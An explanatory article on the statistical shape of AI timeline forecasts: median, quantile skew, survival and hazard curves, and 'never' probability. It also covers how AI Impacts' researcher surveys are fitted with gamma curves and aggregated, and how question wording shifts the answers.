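# The spread and tails of published AI timeline forecasts, and what safety timing models take from them

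## How to describe the shape of a timeline forecast

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These estimates come from surveys of AI researchers, panels and online platforms that collect predictions, individuals who publish their own numbers, and models that extrapolate the growth of computing power. Many forecasters attach probabilities to years, such as a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2038. Together, these probabilities form a timeline distribution, which is a probability distribution over the year the milestone arrives.

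People often summarize a forecast distribution by its median, the year with half the probability before it and half after. Two forecasters can share a median and still disagree about much of what a planner wants to know, such as how likely arrival is in the next three years, how long the wait might plausibly last, and whether another uneventful decade should shorten or lengthen the expected remaining wait. The answers depend on the distribution's shape. The vocabulary for describing shape is mostly old, and much of it comes from statisticians who study how long light bulbs burn and patients live.

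### The cumulative curve and its quantiles

The simplest way to show a timeline distribution is with the cumulative curve F(t), the probability that the milestone has arrived by time t. The curve starts at zero, never falls, and approaches one if the milestone is certain to arrive eventually. A quantile is the year at which the curve reaches a chosen probability. The 10% point is the year by which the forecaster gives arrival a 10% chance, and the 50% point is the median. The 80% interval runs from the 10% point to the 90% point. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses this interval to summarise the dates a person takes seriously, and reminds readers that the forecaster still sees a one-in-five chance of arrival outside it.

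Ord's main example is a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The peak of Kokotajlo's curve (the mode) is in 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Three years of that interval lie before the median and at least twenty after it. Quantile skew puts a number on the lopsidedness:

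quantile skew = (upper quantile + lower quantile − 2 × median) / (upper quantile − lower quantile)

Quantile skew is zero when the two quantiles are equally far from the median and close to one when nearly all of the interval between them lies after the median. With the 10% and 90% points as the quantiles, Kokotajlo's forecast has a skew of at least 17/23, or about 0.74. The result is the same in calendar years and in years from now, because the starting date cancels out. The usual textbook measure of skewness uses cubed distances from the mean, which is a problem for timelines because some reasonable timeline distributions have no finite mean. However, quantile skew does not measure how far the tail extends past the upper quantile. A forecaster could move the last tenth of the probability from the 2060s to the year 3000 without changing it.

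### Survival, hazard and never mass

The late side of a forecast is easier to see on the survival curve, S(t) = 1 − F(t), which gives the probability that the milestone has not arrived by time t. The curve's height long after the median measures the right tail, and the area under the curve is the mean wait. The name comes from fields where the event is usually a death, but Rodríguez's Princeton course notes, *Survival Models*, apply the same mathematics to ages at marriage and to how long people stay in a job.

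Dividing the probability density f(t), which measures how thickly probability lies around time t, by the survival curve gives the hazard rate:

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

The hazard is the chance of arrival in the next year, given that arrival has not yet happened. (Strictly, it is an instantaneous rate, so the chance over a full year is slightly lower. For example, a constant rate of 5.8% a year gives a 5.6% chance.) The density can fall over time even when the hazard does not. A forecaster may put far less probability on 2060 than on 2030, because the milestone will probably have arrived long before 2060, and still think that if it has not arrived by then, the hazard will be as high as ever.

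The survival curve also shows how a forecast changes as time passes without arrival and nobody learns anything else. After *a* years, the probability of still waiting at a later time *t* becomes *S(t)/S(a)*, which is the remaining part of the old curve scaled up. Actuaries routinely make this calculation. *Probability Models in Survival Analysis*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a one-year life insurance policy for a 37-year-old, whose premium depends on her chance of reaching 38 given that she has reached 37.

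S(t) need not fall to zero, because a forecaster may think the milestone might never arrive. The level at which the survival curve flattens out is the never mass. If a forecast stops at some last date, such as 2100, the never mass also includes the probability that the milestone arrives after that date. Rodríguez uses marriage to explain the consequences. Some people never marry, so the whole population has no mean age at marriage, although it has a median if at least half eventually marry. An analyst can work with the whole population or only with those who eventually marry, and has to be clear about which.

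A forecast's numbers depend considerably on whether they cover all outcomes or only those in which the milestone eventually arrives. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to "never" and, conditional on arrival, assumes a constant hazard with a median wait of 12 years. Over all outcomes, the median is 17 years, and there is no 90% point because the cumulative probability cannot exceed 80%. The hazard conditional on eventual arrival stays at 5.8% a year. Over all outcomes, it starts at 4.6% and falls to 1.2% after 48 years, because "never" becomes more likely the longer the milestone goes unreached. The median conditional on arrival is always earlier than the median over all outcomes, unless the probability of "never" is zero.

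### Three curves with one median

Three standard families of curve, each with its median at 12 years, show how little the median fixes about the tail.

The exponential distribution has a constant hazard, here ln 2/12, or about 5.8% a year. Its survival curve, S(t) = e^(−0.058t), reaches 10% after about 40 years. In the lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the wait is normally distributed, so the distribution is symmetric in ratios. If the 10% point is 3 years, a quarter of the median, then the 90% point is 48 years, four times the median. The last curve is a power law, S(t) = 12/(12 + t). For long waits, doubling the wait only halves the probability of still waiting, and survival doesn't fall to 10% until year 108.

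| | Exponential | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% point | 1.8 years | 3 years | 1.3 years |
| Median | 12 years | 12 years | 12 years |
| 90% point | 40 years | 48 years | 108 years |
| Quantile skew | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Mean wait | 17 years | 22 years | infinite |
| Chance of no arrival within 100 years | 0.3% | 2.5% | 10.7% |
| Hazard now | 5.8% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Hazard after 12 years | 5.8% | 6.1% | 4.2% |

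The infinite mean follows from the area rule, because the area under 12/(12 + t) grows without limit. That area is about 27 years over the first century and 53 years over the first millennium. Real forecasts can have tails nearly this long, at least as far as the 90% point. Ord's median for transformative AI (loosely, AI powerful enough to take over the world if its aims were wrong) is 2038, 12 years away, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. His 10% point matches the lognormal's, and his 90% point is almost as late as the power law's.

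The hazard rows show a difference that is not visible in the quantiles. Under the exponential, the hazard is constant, so after 12 years without arrival the median remaining wait is still 12 years. Statisticians call this property memorylessness, and among continuous distributions only the exponential has it. Under the power law, the hazard is 1/(12 + t), so each year without arrival makes arrival in the following year less likely, and after 12 such years the median remaining wait has grown to 24 years. The lognormal's hazard rises from zero to a peak of nearly 7% around the sixth year and then declines.

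A forecaster can have a falling hazard without believing that AI progress will slow down. She may think that the true yearly chance is constant but not know how large it is. Each year in which nothing arrives makes the low values more credible, so her estimate of it falls. If her beliefs about the rate follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/12, averaging over them gives exactly the curve 12/(12 + t). Tom Davidson built an AI forecast on this kind of reasoning in Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). His framework, which Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains, treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of producing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and revises the estimate of that chance after every failure. It generalises Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success at 1/(n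 + 2) after n failures and no success. The power law's hazard has the same form, with 12 in place of 2.

One more family matters for AI timelines, because the large surveys of AI researchers fit it to each respondent's answers. The gamma distribution has a shape a and a rate b, with density

f(t) = b^a t^(a−1) e^(−bt) / Γ(a)

where Γ(a) is a constant that makes the total probability one. The mean is a/b. With a = 1 it is the exponential. When a is a larger whole number, the gamma describes several waits in a row, each with the constant hazard b. The example in NIST's *Gamma*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, is a machine with backup units that take over one after another until the last one fails; for AI one might think of a series of breakthroughs, each of which has to come before the next. With a above 1 the hazard starts at zero and rises towards b, and with a below 1 it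 starts very high and falls towards b. A gamma with a = 2 and a median of 12 years has an 80% interval from 3.8 to 28 years and a quantile skew of only 0.32. Since the hazard of every gamma settles at a fixed positive level, its tail ends up shrinking about as fast as an exponential's. No choice of a and b reproduces the power law's tail.

### Three meanings of "spread"

Averaging several people's forecasts lowers the later hazard in the same way as averaging over one person's uncertainty about the hazard. Suppose one forecaster believes in a constant hazard of 20% a year and another in a constant 1%. The equal-weight average of their distributions has a hazard of 10.5% now and 2.8% after 12 years, though neither forecaster thinks the hazard falls. An aggregate forecast, which combines many people's distributions into one, can therefore have a shape that no individual's forecast has.

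Part of that width is each person's own uncertainty, and part is disagreement between people about where the centre lies. Economists have worked on the distinction for decades, because central banks survey forecasters about inflation and growth. Boero, Smith and Wallis, in *Uncertainty and Disagreement in Economic Prediction* (2008), analysed the Bank of England's quarterly survey, in which outside economists attach probabilities to ranges of each variable. When one averages the individual distributions with equal weights, the two parts add up:

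variance of the average distribution = average individual variance + variance of the individual means

If half the members of a group expect arrival in 10 years and half in 30, each with a standard deviation of 5 years, the average individual variance is 25 and the disagreement adds 100. The average distribution then has a standard deviation of about 11 years, more than double any member's own. A group in which everyone expects 20 years, with a standard deviation of about 11, would produce the same total. Boero and colleagues prefer the average individual variance as the basis for measuring collective uncertainty because it excludes disagreement. Calculating it requires asking each person for probabilities. Economists at the Federal Reserve Board point out that the typical survey, which collects a single best guess from each person, gives no meaningful information about how unsure each of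 them is.

The remaining kind of spread is sampling error, the amount by which an average would differ if other people had answered. In the group with two camps, the average expected wait has a standard error of 1 year with 100 respondents and of 0.1 year with 10,000. More respondents shrink that number as far as one likes, and every one of them may remain as unsure about AI as before. A narrow band around a survey's average curve can therefore go with an 80% interval of many decades. (The variance formula itself needs finite variances, which the power-law curve lacks; quantiles are safer for timelines on that account too.)

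### What a single date leaves out

Timing models are formal models of when to spend money or labour on reducing risk from AI. They need the whole curve because work takes effect at some date, and the survival curve gives the chance that the milestone has not arrived by then. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real impact and gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A plan made only for the next term, the most likely one, would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability.

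For the three curves with a 12-year median, the choice of curve hardly matters for a 15-year project but matters much more for longer ones. All three give a 15-year project a 42% to 44% chance of finishing in time, whereas a planner who used only the single date "12 years from now" would give it no chance. For a 40-year project, the exponential gives 10% and the power law 23%. For a 100-year project, the power law's figure is more than thirty times the exponential's.

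## Surveys of AI researchers: how three answers become a curve

Each respondent to a survey of AI researchers gives three dates or three probabilities, and analysts combine hundreds or thousands of these answers into one timeline distribution. Some of the analysts' choices have a large effect on the distribution's spread and right tail, and others have almost none.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the largest of these surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled AI experts earlier, in 2012–13, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) lists polls from as early as 2009. AI Impacts has now asked nearly the same questions four times, so readers can compare answers across years.

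### The respondents and the questions

According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2016 and 2022 surveys both went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added four more publication venues and got almost four times as many respondents. Respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest, so adding those venues probably does not explain why the 2023 dates are earlier.

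AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
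|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| 50% date for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| 50% date for FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

Respondents were told that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Under both definitions, respondents should consider feasibility rather than adoption, and ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. The two milestones sound almost the same, and the gap of more than fifty years between their dates is largely a puzzle about question wording.

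Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major negative disruption. HLMI answers therefore leave out futures in which, for example, a war halts research for decades. Those futures contain some of the probability in the right tail, where HLMI arrives very late.

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them get fixed-probabilities questions, which ask in how many years the chance of arrival will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get fixed-years questions, which ask for the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 40 years (for FAOL, 10, 20 and 50). *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) published the raw answers from the 2023 survey and reanalysed every later step. The table gives the median answer to each question, with the 15th and 85th percentiles in brackets.

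| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until HLMI is 10%, 50%, 90% likely | 5 (2–20) | 20 (7–50) | 50 (15–100) |
| Years until FAOL is 10%, 50%, 90% likely | 40 (10–100) | 70 (20–200) | 100 (35–500) |
| Chance of HLMI within 10, 20, 40 years | 10% (0–50%) | 30% (4–75%) | 50% (10–95%) |
| Chance of FAOL within 10, 20, 50 years | 0% (0–10%) | 2% (0–30%) | 10% (0–60%) |

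The median answers to the fixed-probabilities questions are much less skewed than the published aggregate curves. For HLMI they have a quantile skew of 0.33. For FAOL they are 40, 70 and 100 years, which is symmetric. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median FAOL answers from 2016 of 50, 100 and 200 years, which also have a skew of 0.33. The three medians in each set may come from different people, so they only roughly describe a typical respondent.

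### Fitting a gamma curve to three points

Grace and colleagues treat each person's answers as three points on a cumulative curve and look for the gamma distribution that comes closest to them. To score a candidate curve F, they take the gap between the person's probability p and the curve's at each of the three times, square the gaps and add them up:

error = (p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

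The gamma with the smallest error then stands in for that person in everything that follows.

A gamma distribution has only two parameters, a shape a and a rate b, so matching someone's 10% and 50% dates also fixes the 90% date. Changing b stretches or squeezes the curve along the time axis, so the ratios between its quantiles depend only on a. This causes little error for the median HLMI answers, since a gamma that reaches 10% at 5 years and 50% at 20 years reaches 90% at about 53 years, close to the stated 50.

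A gamma distribution fits other answers badly. Suppose someone gives 10, 20 and 150 years as her 10%, 50% and 90% points, because she expects HLMI fairly soon but sees a real chance of a long delay. The gamma through her 10% and 50% points reaches 90% after only 35 years and almost 100% by year 150. The gamma through her 50% and 90% points allows for the long delay, but it gives a 38% chance of arrival within 10 years instead of her 10%.

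Squared error favours the curve that omits the tail. Giving 100% at year 150 instead of her 90% adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the error, while giving 38% at year 10 instead of her 10% adds about 0.08. Overshooting a 90% answer can never add more than 0.01, because no probability exceeds 100%, and the same limit applies to undershooting a 10% answer. Missing a 50% answer can add as much as 0.25. When no gamma curve passes through all three points, the curve with the smallest squared error therefore tends to pass close to two of them and far from the 10% or the 90% point.

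Adamczewski found that in the worst fits to the 2023 data, the curve matches two points exactly and misses the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted gamma distribution gives 99.98%. This ten-point difference matters for the right tail because it cuts the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

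He argues for a different measure of error, the log loss:

log loss = −Σ [p log F(t) + (1 − p) log(1 − F(t))]

As F(t) approaches 100%, the last term grows without limit unless p is also 100%. The loss is therefore very large when a curve gives a probability near 100% where the respondent gave 90%. Using log loss eliminates the extreme misses, although a gamma distribution still cannot pass through all three points.

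### Why poor fits barely move the aggregate

Adamczewski informally estimates that squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of respondents. He tried replacing squared error with log loss, using other standard families of curve, and using interpolated curves that pass exactly through all three points. None of these changes affected the survey's aggregate result much. He suggests that this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small.

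Averaging explains part of it. If 15% of the individual curves are ten percentage points too high in some year, the average of all the curves is only 1.5 points too high. Some errors also cancel, because in the same year one person's curve may be too high at its 90% point while another's is too low at its 10% point.

Where the aggregate curve is nearly flat, small errors in probability can still cause large errors in dates. The average HLMI curve takes 63 years to climb from 50% to 80%, so an error of 1.5 percentage points in that range shifts a date by about three years. The average FAOL curve takes more than 700 years to make the same climb, so the same error would shift a date by nearly four decades.

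### Probability beyond the last answer

A fitted curve also extends past each respondent's last answer. The fixed-probabilities questions stop at 90%, so the gamma formula determines how the last 10% is spread out. The fixed-years questions stop at 40 years, and at least half of the people who answered them gave HLMI a chance of 50% or less within that time. For these people, the formula determines the whole upper half of the distribution, including the right tail.

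For the FAOL answers, the curve depends even more on the formula. If a respondent gives the median answers of 0%, 2% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years, the best-fitting gamma reaches 50% after about 150 years and 90% after about 350, even though she expressed no opinion about any date more than 50 years away. At least 15% of respondents to this question gave FAOL a 0% chance within 50 years. Any gamma that starts late enough fits three zeros equally well, whether its median is 300 or 30,000 years away.

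None of the fitted curves assigns any probability to "never" either, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. A respondent who thinks machines will never do every job cannot say so directly in the fixed-probabilities questions. Some may have typed an enormous number instead. The mean answer for the number of years until a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000, while the median was 50.

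### Averaging the probabilities

Grace and colleagues combine the individual curves by averaging their probabilities at each year. If half the respondents give a 20% chance of HLMI by 2040 and half give 60%, the combined probability is 40%. The resulting curve describes the beliefs of someone who thinks one of the respondents is right but has no idea which.

The average can be much more skewed than any of the curves that go into it. For example, three respondents might respectively give the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile answers for HLMI in the table above.

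| | 10% point | 50% point | 90% point | Quantile skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early respondent | 2 years | 7 years | 15 years | 0.23 |
| Middle respondent | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | 0.33 |
| Late respondent | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years | 0.25 |
| Average of their gamma curves | 3.8 years | 19 years | 72 years | 0.55 |

In the first few years, most of the average's probability comes from the early respondent. After 50 years, most of the remaining probability comes from the late respondent, and the average reaches 90% only when the late respondent's curve reaches about 74%. The average's long right tail mostly reflects disagreement about whether to expect HLMI in years or in decades.

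The real survey has the same pattern on a larger scale. With gamma curves and averaged probabilities, Adamczewski gives 20%, 50% and 80% points of 2031, 2047 and 2110 for HLMI. The quantile skew between the 20% and 80% points is 0.59. For FAOL the three points are 2051, 2110 and 2843, with a skew of 0.85. (His FAOL median is six years earlier than the published one.)

Few researchers would say the year 2843 reflects their beliefs. In the fixed-probabilities half of the sample, the median respondent gave FAOL a 90% chance of arriving within a century. The average stays below 80% for eight centuries because a minority's curves are still low in the 2500s, when most are close to 100%. For some of that minority, the gamma formula extrapolated centuries beyond answers about the next 50 years. The figure is therefore good evidence that a substantial minority gave FAOL very little chance this century,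 but it is not a reliable guide to what anyone expects in the 2800s.

The early part of the aggregate curve is better supported, because many respondents answered questions about those years directly. Grace and colleagues put the 10% point at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 10% point for HLMI moved only two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027, while the 50% point moved thirteen years earlier, shrinking the gap between them from 31 years to 20.

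### Taking the median instead

An analyst can also take the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year. The median curve starts below the average curve, crosses it, and ends above it. Adamczewski found this for HLMI, for FAOL and for all four specific occupations in the survey.

His histograms for FAOL show why. For 2040 and 2060, a large majority of respondents give very low probabilities and a few give high ones, which raise the average but barely change the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers cluster near zero and near one. For 2500, a majority of respondents are close to certain, so the median is close to one, but the remaining low answers pull the average down. The median curve therefore reaches 20% later than the average and 80% earlier. The HLMI answers follow the same pattern but are less polarised.

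In the example with three respondents, the median curve is the middle respondent's curve. Its 80% interval runs from 5 years to a little over 50, while the average curve's interval runs from about 4 to 72.

Adamczewski's preferred curve uses the median and pools the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight. He pools them partly because readers tend to remember only one result, usually the HLMI one. Of the seven papers he found that quoted either result from the 2023 survey, six gave only HLMI. His pooled curve reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

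| | 20% point | 50% point | 80% point | Years from 20% to 80% | Quantile skew (20%–80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 | 79 | 0.59 |
| FAOL, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 | 792 | 0.85 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 | 55 | 0.09 |

The pooled curve is narrower than either average, even though it mixes answers to two questions whose published medians are almost 70 years apart. It is also nearly symmetric. A reader who saw only this curve might conclude that AI researchers expect no long tail.

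By 2103, when the pooled median curve reaches 80%, a quarter of the individual curves are still at 25% or lower. How far those curves lie below the median affects the average but not the median, and the average is the more natural choice for a planner who cannot tell which researchers to trust. However, the average gives careless and overconfident answers as much weight as any others, and they influence it most in the tails. Adamczewski calls the average a reasonable option and says he has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement.

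He prefers the median mainly because, unlike the average, it gives the same curve whether one takes the median of the probabilities at each year or the median of the years at each probability. For example, if at least half the respondents give a 50% chance or more by 2060, then at least half have a 50% date in or before 2060.

### Averaging years or odds

Averaging the years at each probability is useless with these answers, even though it would keep disagreement between respondents from widening the result. The distance between the averaged 10% and 90% dates would equal the average length of the respondents' own 80% intervals. But nobody can give a date earlier than today, while there is no limit on how late a date can be, so a few extreme answers can dominate the average. One answer of a million years among a thousand respondents adds a thousand years to it. In the raw means that Adamczewski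 reports, the 50% date for HLMI is about 1,310 years away, against a median of 20, and the 10% date for FAOL is more than 500,000 years away, against a median of 40.

Another candidate is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and to combine n people's odds an analyst multiplies them together and takes the nth root. This method is appealing because it reflects how extreme a small probability is. Adamczewski compares two pairs of forecasts, 1% with 10% and 0.1% with 10%. Their ordinary averages are almost the same, at 5.5% and 5.05%, but their geometric means of odds correspond to probabilities of 3.2% and 1.0%. This sensitivity is an advantage if someone who says 0.1% really has ten times better grounds for doubt than someone who says 1%, but not if they are just overconfident.

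In the AI Impacts data, the method fails before that question arises. A probability of 0% has odds of zero, and multiplying by zero makes the combined odds zero whatever the other respondents said. A probability of 100% has infinite odds and forces the aggregate to 100%. If both occur in the same year, the result is undefined. Many respondents typed 0% or 100%, and in nearly every year many of the fitted curves are so close to one of these values that a computer rounds them to it. Rounding also introduces a bias, because a computer can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to exactly 1.

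An analyst can make the geometric mean of odds usable by replacing extreme probabilities, for example by changing everything below 1% to 1% and everything above 99% to 99%. The result then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limits, so Adamczewski does not recommend this for headline results. He does use it to show how little the ordinary average responds to extreme opinions. For HLMI and FAOL, the ordinary average roughly matches a geometric mean of odds with limits at about 10% and 90%. He points out that these limits are severe, since half the respondents had to answer questions about exactly those probabilities.

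### The confidence band and the range of answers

Grace and colleagues plot their average curves with a narrow 95% confidence band. The band shows only sampling error because they compute it by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the actual respondents, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the average curve varies between samples.

The raw answers vary much more widely. When asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the middle 70% of respondents gave answers from 4% to 75%, and the mean answer was 35%. With about 850 people answering, the 95% margin of error on that mean is only about two percentage points. The band around the HLMI curve narrowed between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues warn in their caption that this reflects the larger sample, not convergence in people's predictions.

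Adamczewski drops the band and shades the middle half of the individual curves instead. On his pooled curve, this shading runs from 1% to 60% in 2048 and from 25% to 100% in 2103. He considered wider ranges, but they covered too much of the plot to be useful, and a range containing 95% of the curves would have covered almost all of it. Some of the width comes from pooling answers to differently worded questions. But answers to the same question also vary widely. When respondents were asked for the chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043, the middle half of their answers ranged from 30% to 90%.

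The band also leaves out any error from researchers who did not reply. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) put the 2023 response rate at 15%, and suggested that researchers who worry little about AI risk may not have opened the survey and would have answered it differently. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which makes a large bias less likely but cannot rule it out, because nobody knows the timelines of those who did not reply. For the 2024 survey, Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds researchers to invite.

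## Experiments on question wording: what widens or narrows the answers

AI Impacts randomly assigned people to one of two question formats in its 2023 survey, so the survey is also an experiment on wording. In the fixed-probabilities format, people named a year for each given probability, and in the fixed-years format, they named a probability for each given year. Each person kept the same format throughout. About 850 people answered the HLMI question in each format, so a big difference between the groups almost certainly comes from the wording and not from who was in which group.

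Grace and colleagues found that the group that named years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while the group that named probabilities reached 50% only at 34 years. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. People who named probabilities also gave later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

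### How far each part of the curve moves

For HLMI, the raw median answers are directly comparable at two points. In the group that named years, the 10% date is 5 years away and the 50% date is 20 years away. In the group that named probabilities, both dates are twice as far away, which moves the 10% date back by 5 years and the 50% date by 20.

Doubling every date would double the length of the 80% interval and leave the quantile skew unchanged. It would also put much more probability beyond any given year. A gamma curve through the first group's 10% and 50% dates gives HLMI a 24% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 81% within 40. The second group's median answers for the same periods are 10%, 30% and 50%, which are 14, 20 and 31 percentage points lower. The chance of waiting more than 40 years is therefore about one in five under the first group's wording and one in two under the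 second's.

If the doubling continued past the last fixed-years question, the second group's 90% date would be about a century away, but no answer in the survey confirms that.

Adamczewski published the 15th and 85th percentile answers, which allow a few more comparisons without curve fitting. In the table below, the early respondent gives the 15th percentile answer when naming years and the 85th percentile answer when naming probabilities, since a high probability means an early forecast. For the late respondent, the percentiles are swapped. As before, the answers in each row may come from different people.

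| | Date from people who named years | Date from people who named probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, early respondent, 50% chance | 7 years | 10 years |
| HLMI, middle respondent, 10% chance | 5 years | 10 years |
| HLMI, middle respondent, 50% chance | 20 years | 40 years |
| HLMI, late respondent, 10% chance | 20 years | 40 years |
| FAOL, early respondent, 10% chance | 10 years | 10 years |
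| FAOL, early respondent, 50% chance | 20 years | between 20 and 50 years |
| FAOL, early respondent, 90% chance | 35 years | more than 50 years |
| FAOL, middle respondent, 10% chance | 40 years | 50 years |

For FAOL, the wording barely moves the 10% dates. The early respondent's is 10 years away in both groups, and the middle respondent's is only a quarter later in the group that named probabilities. The groups differ more at higher probabilities. An early respondent who names years reaches 90% after 35 years, while one who names probabilities is still at 60% after 50. So, at least among early respondents, the late side of the FAOL curve moves most, both in years and in proportion. For the middle respondent, we can compare the groups only at the 10% date. The median answer for 50 years was 10%, so the fixed-years questions don't show when that respondent would reach 50%.

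The answers about retail salespeople cover more of the curve, because people expect machines to be able to do that job sooner. When people named probabilities for fixed years, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043 and a 90% chance by 2073. When they named years for fixed probabilities, about 85% of them put their 50% date no later than 2043, and well over 85% put their 90% date before 2073. A reader could conclude that hardly any researcher expected a wait of more than 50 years, or that a typical researcher gave such a wait a one-in-ten chance, depending on whether they read only the fixed-probabilities answers or only the fixed-years answers.

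The experiment shows that two similar groups of researchers produce different distributions when asked in different formats. Because no one answered in both formats, it cannot show how far any one researcher would contradict herself.

AI Impacts pools both formats before averaging, so some of the width of its published curves comes from the difference between formats. A rough calculation suggests this adds little. Averaging the gamma curve above with a copy stretched to twice its length gives an 80% interval from about 6.5 to 83 years. That interval is 76 years long, only slightly more than the average of the two curves' separate intervals, which are 48 and 96 years long.

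### Explanations from research on judgement

Psychologists have studied this kind of effect with questions that have known answers, such as the year of a historical event. When people give a range that they are, say, 80% sure contains the answer, the range is usually too narrow, a pattern Soll and Klayman (2004) examined in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*. Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson (1999) showed in *Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* that people look much more overconfident when they produce a range themselves than when they attach a probability to a statement.

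A fixed-probabilities question resembles the first kind of task because the 10% and 90% dates are the ends of an 80% interval. If respondents make these intervals too narrow, their 90% dates will be too early and the right tail will be too thin. The FAOL and retail answers fit this prediction at the late end.

Overconfidence in intervals explains the HLMI answers poorly, because narrowing an interval should move its early end later. Suppose a respondent's real 10%, 50% and 90% dates are 10, 40 and 106 years away, roughly as the fixed-years answers imply. If she halves the distance from the median on both sides, she will answer 25, 40 and 73. The people who named years actually answered 5, 20 and 50, so their 10% date was earlier than the other group's and their median was half as far away. The 50% date was also four times as far away as the 10% date in both groups, so there is no sign that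 naming years narrowed the early half of the distribution. Overconfidence may contribute to the thin right tail, but something else must be making all the dates earlier.

Anchoring is another candidate. People who see a number before they make an estimate tend to give an answer closer to it. The two formats put different numbers in front of respondents, so anchoring could work in opposite directions:

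- A fixed-years question about HLMI mentions 10, 20 and 40 years. If respondents take these as a hint about when HLMI is likely to arrive, they should put most of their probability within 40 years. This predicts earlier forecasts from people who name probabilities, which is the opposite of what happened.
- A fixed-probabilities question mentions 10%, 50% and 90%. The last number suggests that HLMI will become nearly certain at some date, and respondents have to name one. This predicts earlier forecasts from people who name years, with the largest effect at the top of the curve, and that is the observed direction.

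The blank boxes may also matter. A researcher who thinks FAOL won't happen soon can type 0% when asked about the next 10 years, as at least half of respondents did, but has no equivalent answer when asked for the date at which the chance reaches 10%. However, this explains the HLMI answers better than the FAOL answers. If the option of typing zero were the main cause, the FAOL 10% dates should differ a lot between formats, and they hardly do.

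A general tendency to give cautious, middling probabilities does not explain the results either, because it would pull low probabilities up towards 50% as well as pulling high ones down. The people who named probabilities gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 10 years, lower than the 24% implied by the other group's dates.

Displayed numbers can greatly change answers to questions about AI. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. The estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question gave example odds of rare events. AI researchers may be less susceptible because of their knowledge of AI and their quantitative training, but a factor of two in a date is small by comparison.

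The best available explanation therefore combines two effects. Having to name a date for 90% probably makes forecasts earlier, and intervals that are too narrow probably thin the tail further. The survey was not designed to separate these effects, but an experiment could do so by varying the numbers in the questions. For example, it could ask some people about 20, 40 and 80 years instead of 10, 20 and 40, or ask for the 10%, 30% and 50% dates and leave out 90%.

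No one knows which wording produces more accurate forecasts. Evidence that people are overconfident when they produce intervals somewhat favours the fixed-years questions, but it comes from questions whose answers researchers could look up. HLMI has not arrived, and a single arrival date would be weak evidence about the accuracy of a whole distribution. The survey's 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model, offer a better test. Respondents also forecast these in both formats and gave most of them at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years, so researchers could eventually compare the accuracy of the two formats. For now, Grace and colleagues treat the size of the effect as evidence against relying on either answer.

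### Tasks and occupations

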